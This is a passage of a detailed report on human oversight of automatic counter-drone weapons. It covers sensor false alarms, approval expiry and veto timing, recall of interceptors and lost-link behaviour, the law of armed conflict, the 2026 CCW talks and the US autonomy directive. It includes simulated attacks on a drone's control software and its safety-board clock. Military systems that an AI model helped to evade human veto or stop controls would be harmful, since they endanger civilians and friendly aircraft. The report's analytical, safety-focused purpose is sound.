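In the depot example, an alarm that is 9% likely to be correct would pass the threshold for the friendly quadcopters but fall far short of the one for the helicopter. The operator would also spend time checking something harmless for about ten out of every 11 such alarms.

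If a classifier of the same quality on a second sensor also flags the track, the probability that the track is hostile rises from 9% to about 91%, but only if the two classifiers make their mistakes independently. A large bird that looks like a drone on radar might also look like one to a camera at long range.

False-alarm rates also depend on which harmless things the testers include. *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026) examines a detector that listens for the radio link between a drone and its controller. After eight seconds, it confirmed 59 of 60 real links and rejected all 20 recordings of background radio noise. But it also wrongly confirmed a link in 30 of 60 recordings that contained only a controller's signal.

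The same study tried a stricter rule that lets the detector leave difficult cases undecided. With this rule, false confirmations from controllers fell from 35% to 5%, but the share of real links confirmed also fell, from 90% to 40%. The detector left 42% of the recordings undecided. If it passed those cases to a person, that person would have many more decisions to make. Listening for eight seconds also uses much of the 20 seconds available against the small drone.

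Sensors that run all day need particularly low false-alarm rates. For this reason, *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (2026) sets its microphone-based detectors to false-alarm rates of 1% and 5% and measures how many drones they still find. Even a 1% rate can be a burden, because a detector that made one judgement every second would raise about 36 false alarms an hour.

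### Approvals that expire and windows for a veto

An approval is based on the situation at one moment, so a system needs a rule for how long the approval stays valid. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation in which both the threat report and the human authorisation expire.

An intruding drone flew in from the sea at 6 m/s towards a coast guarded by two drones and a ground vehicle. Radar and a radio detector both had to detect a hostile drone, and a camera had to confirm it. The software then sent a drone to intercept only if a confirmed threat report and an authorisation for the same target were valid at the same time. Each threat report stayed valid for 10 seconds and each authorisation for 15.

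The researchers delayed the authorisation by 0, 5, 10 or 20 seconds and tested each delay 20 times. The system launched the mission in all 20 runs at each of the three shorter delays and in none at 20 seconds. The intruder stayed in the camera's view for about 8.5 seconds, and each new sighting renewed the threat report. The last report therefore expired about 18.5 seconds after the first confirmation, and no valid threat remained in the system when a later authorisation arrived.

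The 18.5-second limit depends on the camera's position and the chosen expiry times, so it would be different at another site. But the result shows that an expiry rule can stop a late approval from starting an attack based on old information. Borghoff and colleagues recommend considering both the expected human decision time and how often the sensors report when setting the expiry time. The drone's speed also matters, since the simulated intruder moved 60 metres in ten seconds, while a drone flying at 50 m/s would move 500 metres.

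An approval also needs a limit on what it permits. In the simulation, one approval could release several missions while it remained valid. An early version of the software kept choosing whichever defending drone was nearest to the intruder, so it sent both defending drones after the same target and they collided. A later version fixed this by assigning each target only once. An approval to fire a gun would similarly have to specify whether it covers a second burst.

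The supervisor in these tests was a script, so the study did not measure how long a person takes to decide. The sensors were simulated, and all the runs used one stretch of coast. With only 20 runs per case, zero launches is compatible with a true launch rate of up to 16%. The camera pointed in a fixed direction. When the intruder came from behind or far to one side, the system never confirmed the threat, so it could not have launched an interceptor even with approval.

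In supervised automatic mode, the system can announce a shot and wait a set time for a veto. This window has to fit into the same available time as an approval. Suppose the software announces shots at five drones at once and gives the supervisor ten seconds to object. If each check takes ten seconds, the supervisor can check one drone, and the system fires at the other four without a check. If the windows open one after another, the supervisor can check all five but saves no time compared with approving them. The supervisor has as many checks to make with a veto as with approval, but with a veto the system fires when time runs out. Experiments have examined whether people use even a long window well.

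Approving drones in groups saves time. If each approval took ten seconds, twelve drones approaching from three directions would take 120 seconds to approve individually and 30 seconds as three groups. The risk of including a friendly drone grows with the size of the group. If each track is independently 99% likely to be hostile, there is about an 11% chance that at least one of the 12 is not. A safer design would lock the list of tracks when the person approves it, so that a friendly drone flying into the same area later doesn't become a target.

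### Stopping an engagement that has begun

"Stop firing" can mean different things for a missile that is already in the air. American forces use short code words for such orders, and Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multiservice Brevity Codes* (2002) defines three that matter here:

- **Cease engagement:** stop the firing sequence against a particular target. Guided missiles already in flight continue to intercept it.
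- **Cease fire:** stop firing or do not open fire, but complete any intercept already in flight and keep tracking.
- **Hold fire:** an emergency order to stop firing on a particular target and destroy any missiles in flight towards it.

A crew that has just recognised a friendly aircraft needs "hold fire", because the other two orders would let the missile continue. "Hold fire" is easy to confuse with "weapons hold", a control status that restricts when a unit may fire. The designer of an emergency stop must also decide whether it should stop missiles already in flight, since a button that only prevents new launches would not save an aircraft with a missile on the way. The difference also matters legally, because of the duty to cancel an attack.

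Each effector has a moment after which no order can undo the shot. The table infers those moments from how the effectors work.

| Effector | Last moment to recall it | What a stop can do |
|---|---|---|
| Gun | When each round leaves the barrel | End the burst; rounds in the air continue |
| Missile without a command link | Launch | Prevent further launches only |
| Missile that accepts a destruct or abort command | A few seconds before impact | Destroy or divert it; debris may still fall |
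| Interceptor drone | A few seconds before impact, if its radio link works | Turn it away or bring it back |
| High-energy laser | When the heat has damaged a part the aircraft needs to fly | Switch off the beam; the damage remains |
| High-power microwave weapon | When it emits the pulse | Prevent the next pulse only |
| Jammer | When the drone crashes or can no longer recover | Switch it off so that the link can return |
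| Takeover of the control link | When the drone lands or crashes | Steer it somewhere safer or release it |

The 5 km example gives an estimate of the "few seconds" for an interceptor. An interceptor launched at the last useful moment flies for 12.5 seconds and closes on the drone at 130 m/s. If the operator needs two seconds to react and the interceptor needs one to receive the order and turn away, the operator must start reacting at least three seconds before impact, when the interceptor and drone are about 390 metres apart. The operator can therefore recall the interceptor only during the first 9.5 seconds of its flight.

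Recall also depends on a working radio link. CSDS (2026), a policy brief on drone warfare, describes interceptor drones that keep tracking a target by its shape after a person has locked onto it, even if jamming cuts the link. This is useful against an enemy who jams, but the person may be unable to call off the attack after locking on.

Other designs make recall easier. The American manufacturer Raytheon tested a version of its Coyote interceptor that disables drones without hitting them, and it brought down at least ten in Army trials. Axios' *RTX downs drone swarms at Army trials* (2026) describes footage in which enemy drones fall almost as soon as the Coyote passes, and the interceptor then lands in a net for reuse. Raytheon says that a crew can recall the interceptor and send it out again (Taylor, 2026, in Military Embedded Systems). The crew can therefore call off an attack after launch,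 but not once the Coyote has disabled the drone.

A friendly drone that is still flying when the crew switches off a jammer may reconnect to its pilot. By then, it may already have started flying home automatically, perhaps through another unit's field of fire.

### What happens when contact is lost

A counter-drone system can lose sight of the target, lose its link to the operator or lose its link to an interceptor, and each failure needs its own response.

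When the system loses sight of the target, it can no longer confirm what it is about to hit. In the simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, the intercepting drone held the intruder's last known position until the mission expired and then returned. *Project SCOUT* (2026) describes an interceptor drone that guards a perimeter. Its software uses a counter to handle complete losses of visual tracking and sends steering commands only while the controller is enabled. Disabling the controller stops the pursuit commands, but a safe stop also needs a rule for where a fast-moving aircraft goes next.

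If the operator's link fails in semi-automatic mode, the weapon does not fire because it receives no approval. In supervised automatic mode, the system can no longer receive a veto, so it may keep firing unless its designers have programmed it to stop.

A system that stops engaging when it loses the link to its operator is safer for friendly aircraft, but the enemy can jam the link and then attack. The American handbook recommends preparing for network failures by processing data locally and delegating the authority to decide, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. A person beside the weapon could then take over from a distant operator. Another compromise would be to stop the guns at once but let the defenders' jammer continue for a short preset time.

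A stop command must also reach the weapon when other parts of the system fail. Borghoff and colleagues tested this with an automatic safety board that could block dangerous movements by a defending drone. They simulated an attacker who had taken over the drone's control software and was steering the drone towards a building. When the safety board relied on that same software to block the movement, the block failed and the drone hit the building in all ten runs. When a separate gate blocked the software's commands before they reached the autopilot, the drone stopped about six metres short in all ten runs.

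The board in this test reacted to sensor readings, and the researchers did not simulate the physical emergency stop in their design. But a person's stop button would have the same weakness if it only sent a request to the software it was meant to stop. The gate in the test was software on the same computer, so showing that it survives an attack on the whole machine would require a test on separate hardware.

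The board's clock was also a weak point. The board blocked all movement when a sensor reading was more than two seconds old. When the researchers held its clock at zero, it blocked every command and grounded a working drone. In a separate test, they froze the clock at a plausible time, and the board failed to detect that its sensors had stopped reporting. An attacker who controls the clock could therefore shut down the defence or keep it acting on old data. Borghoff and colleagues recommend giving the safety board its own timer, which the rest of the system can't alter.

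## What international law requires

No treaty in force has rules specifically for automatic counter-drone systems. In wartime they come under the general law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. Most of its written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, China, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

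The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Türkiye have not ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Customary law, which arises from what states generally do and accept as binding, still requires them to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. States disagree about whether customary law also requires them to review new weapons.

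### Review before a weapon enters service

Article 36 of the Protocol applies earliest, while a state is still studying, developing or buying a weapon. The state must determine whether using the weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". A state buying a weapon must conduct its own review even if the manufacturer's government has already done one. The Protocol does not oblige states to publish the results.

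The review of a counter-drone gun depends heavily on its mode. In manual mode, reviewers mainly need to know whether the gun hits what the operator aims at. If a software update later lets the gun select targets itself, they also need to know how often the classifier mistakes other objects for hostile drones. The Protocol does not define how large a change makes a weapon "new", but there is good reason to review the gun again after such an update because it changes what the gun will fire at.

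Test results are of limited use to reviewers unless the tests include the harmless objects the system will meet. The radio detector in the previous section would have looked faultless to anyone who saw only its results against background noise. Reviewers can also attach conditions to their approval, because automatic fire that is lawful in closed airspace at sea may be unlawful beside an airport.

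### Which aircraft the defence may attack

Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. Under Article 49, any violent act against the enemy counts as an attack, even when the force using it is defending itself. Shooting down an enemy drone on its way to a fuel depot is therefore an attack, and the crew defending the depot has the same basic duties as a bomber crew.

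Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time. The table applies this test to aircraft that a counter-drone crew might see.

| Aircraft | Position under the law of armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Enemy one-way attack drone | Military objective by nature |
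| Commercial quadcopter that enemy soldiers use for scouting | Military objective because of its use |
| Journalist's or farmer's quadcopter | Civilian object, unless someone puts it to military use |
| Airliner or civil helicopter | Civilian object, normally with civilians on board |
| Enemy medical helicopter | Special protection, which depends partly on where it flies and what the two sides have agreed |
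| Friendly military aircraft | The rule of distinction does not protect it; the rules of engagement should |

A quadcopter's model is weak evidence of its legal status, because soldiers and farmers may fly the same one. The International Committee of the Red Cross says in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and tanks, are much less likely to be civilian when the weapon strikes. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. By the same reasoning, automatic fire is easier to justify against one-way attack drones than against commercial quadcopters.

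Article 52 presumes, in case of doubt, that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not in military use. This presumption clearly covers an airliner, but it may not cover a quadcopter over a trench, because so many of the drones there are military. The Protocol doesn't specify how certain the attacker must be as a percentage, so it neither endorses nor forbids numerical thresholds like those in the previous section.

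The control status "weapons free" fits poorly with these rules. A civilian drone is neither friendly nor hostile, so a crew that fires at everything not identified as friendly will eventually fire at one. A commander can lawfully use this status only with good reason to believe that no civilian aircraft are present, for example because the authorities have closed the airspace and warned its users.

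Article 57 also requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target. States usually take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A crew with 52 seconds to decide may be required to turn a camera towards the drone, while a crew with less than three seconds may not have time to. In fully automatic mode, those who set the limits and switch the system on are the people who plan and decide, so they have to build verification into the settings, for instance by requiring two different sensors to agree.

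### Falling debris and jamming

Under the rule of proportionality in Article 51, even an attack on a military objective is unlawful if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage. Article 57 adds that the attacker must choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. For example, if a gun crew can hit a drone over open fields, it should not wait until the drone is over the edge of a town.

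The answer also depends on the drone. Some danger from wreckage may be acceptable to stop a large warhead on its way to an ammunition depot but excessive to stop a small scouting drone. The rule refers only to military advantage, while the main benefit of stopping an attack drone heading for an apartment block is humanitarian. This causes little difficulty in practice because destroying an enemy weapon is a military advantage in itself.

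The wreckage often falls on the defender's own towns. The wording on proportionality does not distinguish between the defender's civilians and the other side's, although a government might argue that the rules on attacks exist to protect the latter. Either way, Article 58 requires each party to protect civilians under its control. As far as feasible, the party must move them away from military objectives and avoid placing such objectives in densely populated areas. A commander who puts a gun on a school roof to defend a nearby headquarters may breach this duty before firing it.

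Software can apply a proportionality rule only after people have turned it into settings. A commander might draw no-fire zones, set a minimum height for interceptions, or permit only jamming near a hospital. These settings work while the surroundings stay the same. A road that is empty at noon may be full of evacuation buses by six, and a system without a person watching would need some other way to detect them.

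Jamming may not be an "attack" in the Protocol's sense, because blocking a radio link involves no violence. But if jamming makes the drone crash, the result is much like shooting it down, and the rules on attacks should apply. Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, including those that are not attacks, so a crew that jams satellite navigation near an airport must consider the airliners using it. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio frequencies, lets states run military radio installations freely but requires them to prevent harmful interference as far as possible.

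### The duty to cancel an attack

Article 57(2)(b) obliges the attacker to call off or pause an attack once it is clear that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the civilian harm would probably be excessive.

In semi-automatic mode, this duty is fairly easy to apply. An operator who sees a civil transponder reply must reject the proposed engagement or, if the weapon has already been launched, use any means of recall it allows. An American crew that can still destroy a missile in flight must therefore order "hold fire" rather than "cease fire". Once recall is impossible, the operator can only prevent further shots.

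In fully automatic mode, there may be nobody who can notice the mistake. The duties to verify the target and to choose the means of attack fall on the people who plan or decide on the attack, but the duty to cancel it is not assigned to anyone in particular, so it can be read in two ways.

On the stricter reading, a person must be able to intervene. Software can detect only the mistakes its designers anticipated, but a supervisor may hear a pilot's radio call or know that a rescue helicopter has taken off. Austria took this general view of autonomous weapons in September 2026, when its delegate said humans "must always remain in control" over them, according to a transcript of preparatory talks, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

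On the other reading, limits set beforehand can be enough. A system could stop by itself when an aircraft gives a friendly reply, enters a no-fire zone or disappears from one of the sensors. Türkiye stated on 4 September 2026 that references to control and human judgement should not require constant direct human control at every phase, according to a United Nations transcript. It also accepted autonomous functions within mission parameters authorised by a human. Russia also supports human control, but would let each state decide its form.

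The law on older weapons gives this view some support. Armies fire shells and missiles that nobody can recall, and that alone does not make them unlawful. But a gunner chooses the target shortly before firing such a weapon, while an automatic gun left on overnight selects targets hours after the last human decision, when much more may have changed.

The precautions required also depend on what counts as "an attack". If each engagement is a separate attack, the defenders must be able to verify each target and cancel each engagement. If a whole night's operation is a single attack, a commander could claim to have taken all the precautions before the night began. The first reading fits Article 49 better, since every shot at a new target is a separate act of violence.

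The Protocol does not expressly require human supervision, but a system that cannot stop itself and that nobody can stop is hard to reconcile with the duty to cancel an attack. A system with reliable rules for holding fire may comply without constant supervision when it operates for a short period in closed airspace. Near civil traffic, a person will often have information that the software lacks, so it would be difficult to argue that a system that leaves that person out meets the duty to take feasible precautions. A supervisor's presence is also not sufficient if several veto windows expire at once.

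### Who is responsible for a wrongful engagement

If an automatic gun shoots down a civil helicopter during an armed conflict, the operator's criminal liability depends partly on their state of mind. The Protocol treats certain wilful attacks on civilians as grave breaches, and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court covers attacks intentionally directed at civilians. An operator who honestly believed that the helicopter was a drone did not intend to attack civilians. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient in its Galić judgment of 2003, but not negligence. An operator who approved every proposal without looking might therefore face a charge before some courts and not others.

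The commander can be responsible for ordering automatic mode, for example after ignoring warnings that the classifier confuses helicopters with large drones. Articles 86 and 87 also require commanders to prevent and punish crimes by their subordinates. That duty does little to establish the commander's responsibility in this case, because a gun cannot commit a crime and the operator may not have committed one.

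A state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is found guilty. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and it may owe compensation for violations. It cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software its forces chose to use. But if the forces took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake, there may be no violation, and the victims' families may have no claim under the Protocol.

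*Autonomous Armed Drones and the Challenges to Consensus*, a book chapter, discusses whether drones that choose whom to attack create an "accountability gap". The concern also applies to automatic defences. The programmer, the weapons reviewer, the commander and the operator may each have contributed a small error, none serious enough to be a crime.

Soldiers who make honest mistakes with manual weapons also escape criminal liability, so this gap existed before automation. But automation can widen it, because in automatic mode nobody has formed a belief about the particular helicopter that a court could examine. Investigators would have to rely on the settings, the test results and the system's log of what its sensors detected.

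### Outside armed conflict

Most counter-drone crews at home bases work in peacetime, when the Protocol's rules on attacks do not apply. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence against an armed attack. A foreign drone that crosses the border to take photographs violates the state's sovereignty, but a government would struggle to call the incursion an armed attack. Whether a crew may bring the drone down then depends largely on the state's powers under domestic law.

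In its discussion of law enforcement, the ICRC notes that human rights law allows potentially lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A drone has nobody on board, so the danger to life comes mainly from falling wreckage, stray rounds and crewed aircraft being mistaken for drones. Whether force is necessary depends on the particular situation, so a commander can hardly judge it hours in advance for every drone that might appear. This favours manual or semi-automatic mode in peacetime, especially for guns and missiles.

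The Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, gives civil aircraft further protection. Its parties adopted Article 3 *bis* in 1984, the year after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The article forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight or to endanger the people on board during an interception. It does not change states' rights under the UN Charter, including the right to self-defence.

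The article does not mention drones, but other parts of the convention treat pilotless aircraft as aircraft. Read literally, the ban therefore covers a hobbyist's foreign-registered quadcopter. But the ban is evidently meant to save the lives of people on board, so the case for protecting an empty drone is much weaker. A crew that takes over the control link and lands the quadcopter safely largely avoids this legal problem.

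### The text adopted in September 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons regulates particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. In 2023 its parties instructed a group of governmental experts to formulate elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The elements are not a treaty, and Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that they create no new obligations.

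*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! blog article by the lawyer Aurel Sari, examines the definition in paragraph 25. The definition covers weapons and technological components that operate together and, without intervention by a person operating the system, can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life".

The definition does not exempt a system because its purpose is defensive. On the last day, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function but not adopted them. An automatic gun built to shoot at drones would therefore fall within the definition if it can also select and engage a target in a way that kills someone. A jammer is harder to classify because it would kill only indirectly,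 for instance by making a drone fall on a person.

Semi-automatic systems fall outside the definition if the operator's approval counts as intervention. An earlier draft also covered weapons needing "only nominal human input after activation", according to *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by the campaign group Article 36. The main sentence of the adopted definition has no such phrase, so a state could argue that even a hurried approval takes a system outside it.

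The definition distinguishes a "specific group of targets" from a general class. In the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that people must have determined the specific group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. By this reasoning, a crew that approves twelve tracks on its screen has chosen a specific group. If the crew instead permits fire at all small drones in a zone, the system chooses targets from a class and remains within the definition.

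Sari also thinks the phrase "operating together" could affect weapons reviews. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested that a part counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, since the battery can fire without it. "Operating together" is looser, and in a network of sensors, software and weapons, as many counter-drone systems are, the combination may change from one engagement to the next. States might then have to review a radar or an analysis program under Article 36 because it can send data to an autonomous weapon.

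The status of the reviews also changed during the talks. In January, observers complained that the draft presented them as recommendations (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). By the last day, Türkiye was listing the paragraph on reviews among those that used "must", while insisting that each state apply it only according to its existing obligations.

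The longest dispute was over human control. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that in March the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". A commander could exercise judgement by choosing the settings before an operation, whereas control suggests a continuing ability to affect what the weapon does.

The draft delegates had at the start of September was more detailed. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it called for a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, time and area, and an ability to deactivate the weapon. Under the draft, only a human could change the system's targets and mission parameters. Human Rights Watch wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgement" and "control".

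According to the chair's summary a week later, the adopted elements require "control and human judgement" to ensure compliance with the law, and they specify how people exercise both. In that phrase, "human" modifies only "judgement". The summary does not mention an emergency stop or human approval of each target.

The Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had forced out a requirement for humans to review targets that AI selects (cited in IANS, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, 2026). The changes, made in the final 15 hours, also removed wording that such weapons must be "predictable and reliable", according to the same report (cited in Yu, *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, 2026). The Post relied on anonymous sources, but Austria publicly complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. In the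 chair's summary, the elements instead require that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances.

### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's parties then had to decide at a review conference in Geneva whether to negotiate a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). More than 70 states had already backed negotiations based on the draft elements.

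Supporters of a treaty want common rules before autonomous weapons spread. Austria argued that differing national interpretations could undermine existing law and that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. The ICRC fears that autonomous weapons designed to attack people will reach armed groups and police forces. It wants to ban these weapons and limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

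Russia answered that existing law applies in full and that nobody had made a convincing case for new restrictions. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war. The United States had voted against a separate UN resolution on military AI because it feared an unhelpful "global governance" regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Türkiye did not want the experts' work to become the basis for a binding treaty. Britain and China focused more on procedure, and both sought a new mandate that the parties could agree on by consensus.

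Consensus gives every party a veto, and the text weakened steadily during the last night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the changes. It appeared in a publication of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. A proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m., the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they had been removed by 3:30 a.m.

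The conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but no mandate for a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, while campaigners called the mandate watered down. The same month, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China called in its account of the meeting for AI to remain "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary described an agreement on human involvement in military decisions, but Voice of America reported that no written statement included it.

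## National rules on who may authorise automatic fire

International law limits what a counter-drone system may attack but does not specify who may switch it to automatic fire. Governments decide that in their own rules, which few publish in detail. The United States does so in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023.

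### How the American directive classifies weapons

The directive classifies weapons by what they can do once activated. An autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

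Fully automatic mode is therefore autonomous under the US definitions, with or without a supervisor. Semi-automatic mode is semi-autonomous if approving the machine's proposal counts as selecting the target. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the human as "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised autonomous weapons and "out of the loop" for fully autonomous weapons.

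Manual mode has no category of its own. A weapon can count as semi-autonomous if its software only tracks targets, points them out to the operator or times the shot. The Smart Shooter rifle sight would probably qualify, although it operates in manual mode.

A weapon with both semi-automatic and automatic modes counts as autonomous under the directive, even if its crew normally approves every shot. A software update that added an automatic mode to the remote weapon station at the fuel depot would therefore make the station an autonomous weapon.

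### The exemption for local defence

In the United States, most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. They check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon keeps to the intended time and area, and that it takes account of risks to anything that is not a target.

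Many automatic counter-drone weapons can skip this senior review. A weapon is exempt if it meets four conditions:

- An operator supervises it.
- It selects and engages only materiel, which means equipment and not people.
- It provides local defence against attempted attacks that are time-critical or come in saturating numbers.
- It protects an installation with personnel, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

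The gun at the depot would qualify if the depot is staffed and someone is watching the system. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, even if the attack is not time-critical.

These conditions leave some likely uses outside the exemption. An unsupervised gun needs senior review. On a literal reading, an automatic gun that protects a platoon on foot in open country also needs it, because the platoon is neither an installation nor a platform. The exemption is for intercepting attacks, so it may not cover firing on a quadcopter that only takes photographs.

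The ban on targeting people prevents the system from selecting a person as the target, but people may still be aboard what it hits. An enemy helicopter is materiel even with a crew inside, and Patriot and Aegis are designed partly to shoot down crewed aircraft.

The directive exempts autonomous weapons that apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force" against materiel, such as jammers, from the three officials' approval, whether or not anyone supervises them. A base could therefore let a jammer start by itself at night, provided it followed the department's separate policy on non-lethal weapons. The directive does not specifically cover a jammed drone that crashes into a crowd, and it does not specify whether a high-power microwave weapon counts as non-lethal for this exemption.

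### What exempt weapons must still do

An exempt weapon must still undergo realistic testing, including against opponents who take countermeasures. After it enters service, further testing must show that changes to the system have not weakened critical safety features. The directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure, so a test in which every drone behaves as expected would not be enough.

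The operator's display must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. It must also show the system's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. The Navy's "manual" mode for Phalanx is an example of the confusion these rules address.

The directive does not limit how many targets one supervisor may watch or set a minimum time for a veto. The nearest thing to a standard is its definition of a supervised weapon, which requires that the operator be able to end engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that a system does not meet this definition if it announces five shots at once and waits ten seconds, because the supervisor has time to check only one of them.

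Legal review and operator training are also compulsory. The acquisition office must make sure someone documents why a weapon is exempt. Commanders in the field may not use a weapon outside the terms of its exemption without specific approval, so a commander who leaves a gun in automatic mode with no one supervising it has probably broken the directive.

The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. It does not specify who may turn on automatic mode. Commanders decide through the rules of engagement and their own orders whether a captain, a lieutenant or the operator may do so. According to the Congressional Research Service, "human judgment" in the directive means broad human involvement in how, when, where and why the weapon is used, and does not require manual control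 of it.

### From the 2012 text to the 2023 text

The 2023 revision kept the main structure but made several changes that affect counter-drone weapons. The table compares the current text with the Department of Defense original, which received only administrative changes in 2017.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People as targets | Exemption for supervised weapons excludes "selecting humans as targets" | Exemption covers only materiel targets |
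| What a supervised weapon may defend without senior review | Manned installations; manned platforms, from on board | Also covers weapons linked by network from elsewhere, and uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Loss of communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select new targets by itself | No specific rule |
| When a weapon cannot keep to the operator's intentions | It must stop or ask the operator if it runs out of time | The same, but for area and other limits as well as time |
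| Meaning of target selection | The "determination" that a target is to be engaged | The "identification" of a target for engagement |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot remove the legal review | No such exception in the waiver clause, though another clause still requires legal reviews |

The reference to networks probably matters most. A modern base may rely on a radar on one hill, a gun on another and an operator in a bunker between them. The 2012 text of the directive did not make clear whether a gun outside the perimeter was exempt, and it let a ship claim the exemption only for weapons on board. The 2023 text covers both arrangements, but it also makes the defence more dependent on links that an enemy can jam. It also dropped the specific rule on lost communications, which leaves designers to decide what a supervised weapon does when its link fails.

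Officials have sometimes described the policy as stricter than its text. In January 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, of the Pentagon's joint office for defence against small drones, told reporters that existing policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point in the decision cycle. But the 2012 directive, then in force, allowed supervised weapons to select and engage targets during saturation attacks. Pelini may have been describing the orders that counter-drone units worked under, which can be stricter than the directive. His statement is good evidence of practice at the time, but not of what the directive permitted.

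In June 2026, a defence official told the Washington news site NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the statement in full. The directive does not require a human in the loop, and the Congressional Research Service states that American policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

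### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy on artificial intelligence across the military and intelligence agencies. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That definition would cover both a supervisor with a veto and an officer who reads the log in the morning and changes the settings.

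The deadline fell on 3 September, but no updated directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the latest published version. The department might have issued a new one without releasing it, but a law passed for the 2024 financial year requires the secretary to notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected to the timetable within a week. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy could try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident in a country that hosts American forces, because the host government might then close their bases. Gallego asked six questions, including whether the department had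 assessed this risk and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and wanted answers by 26 June.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a senior Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the current text was drafted to adapt to new technology and that the armed forces have their own reasons to want reliable weapons. The point about reliability is fair for weapons that might hit their own crews, but weaker for risks that fall mainly on people living around a base. Horowitz also saw an opening for Congress to put the central role of human decisions into law.

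Outsiders can't easily judge who is right because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

### What Congress requires and proposes

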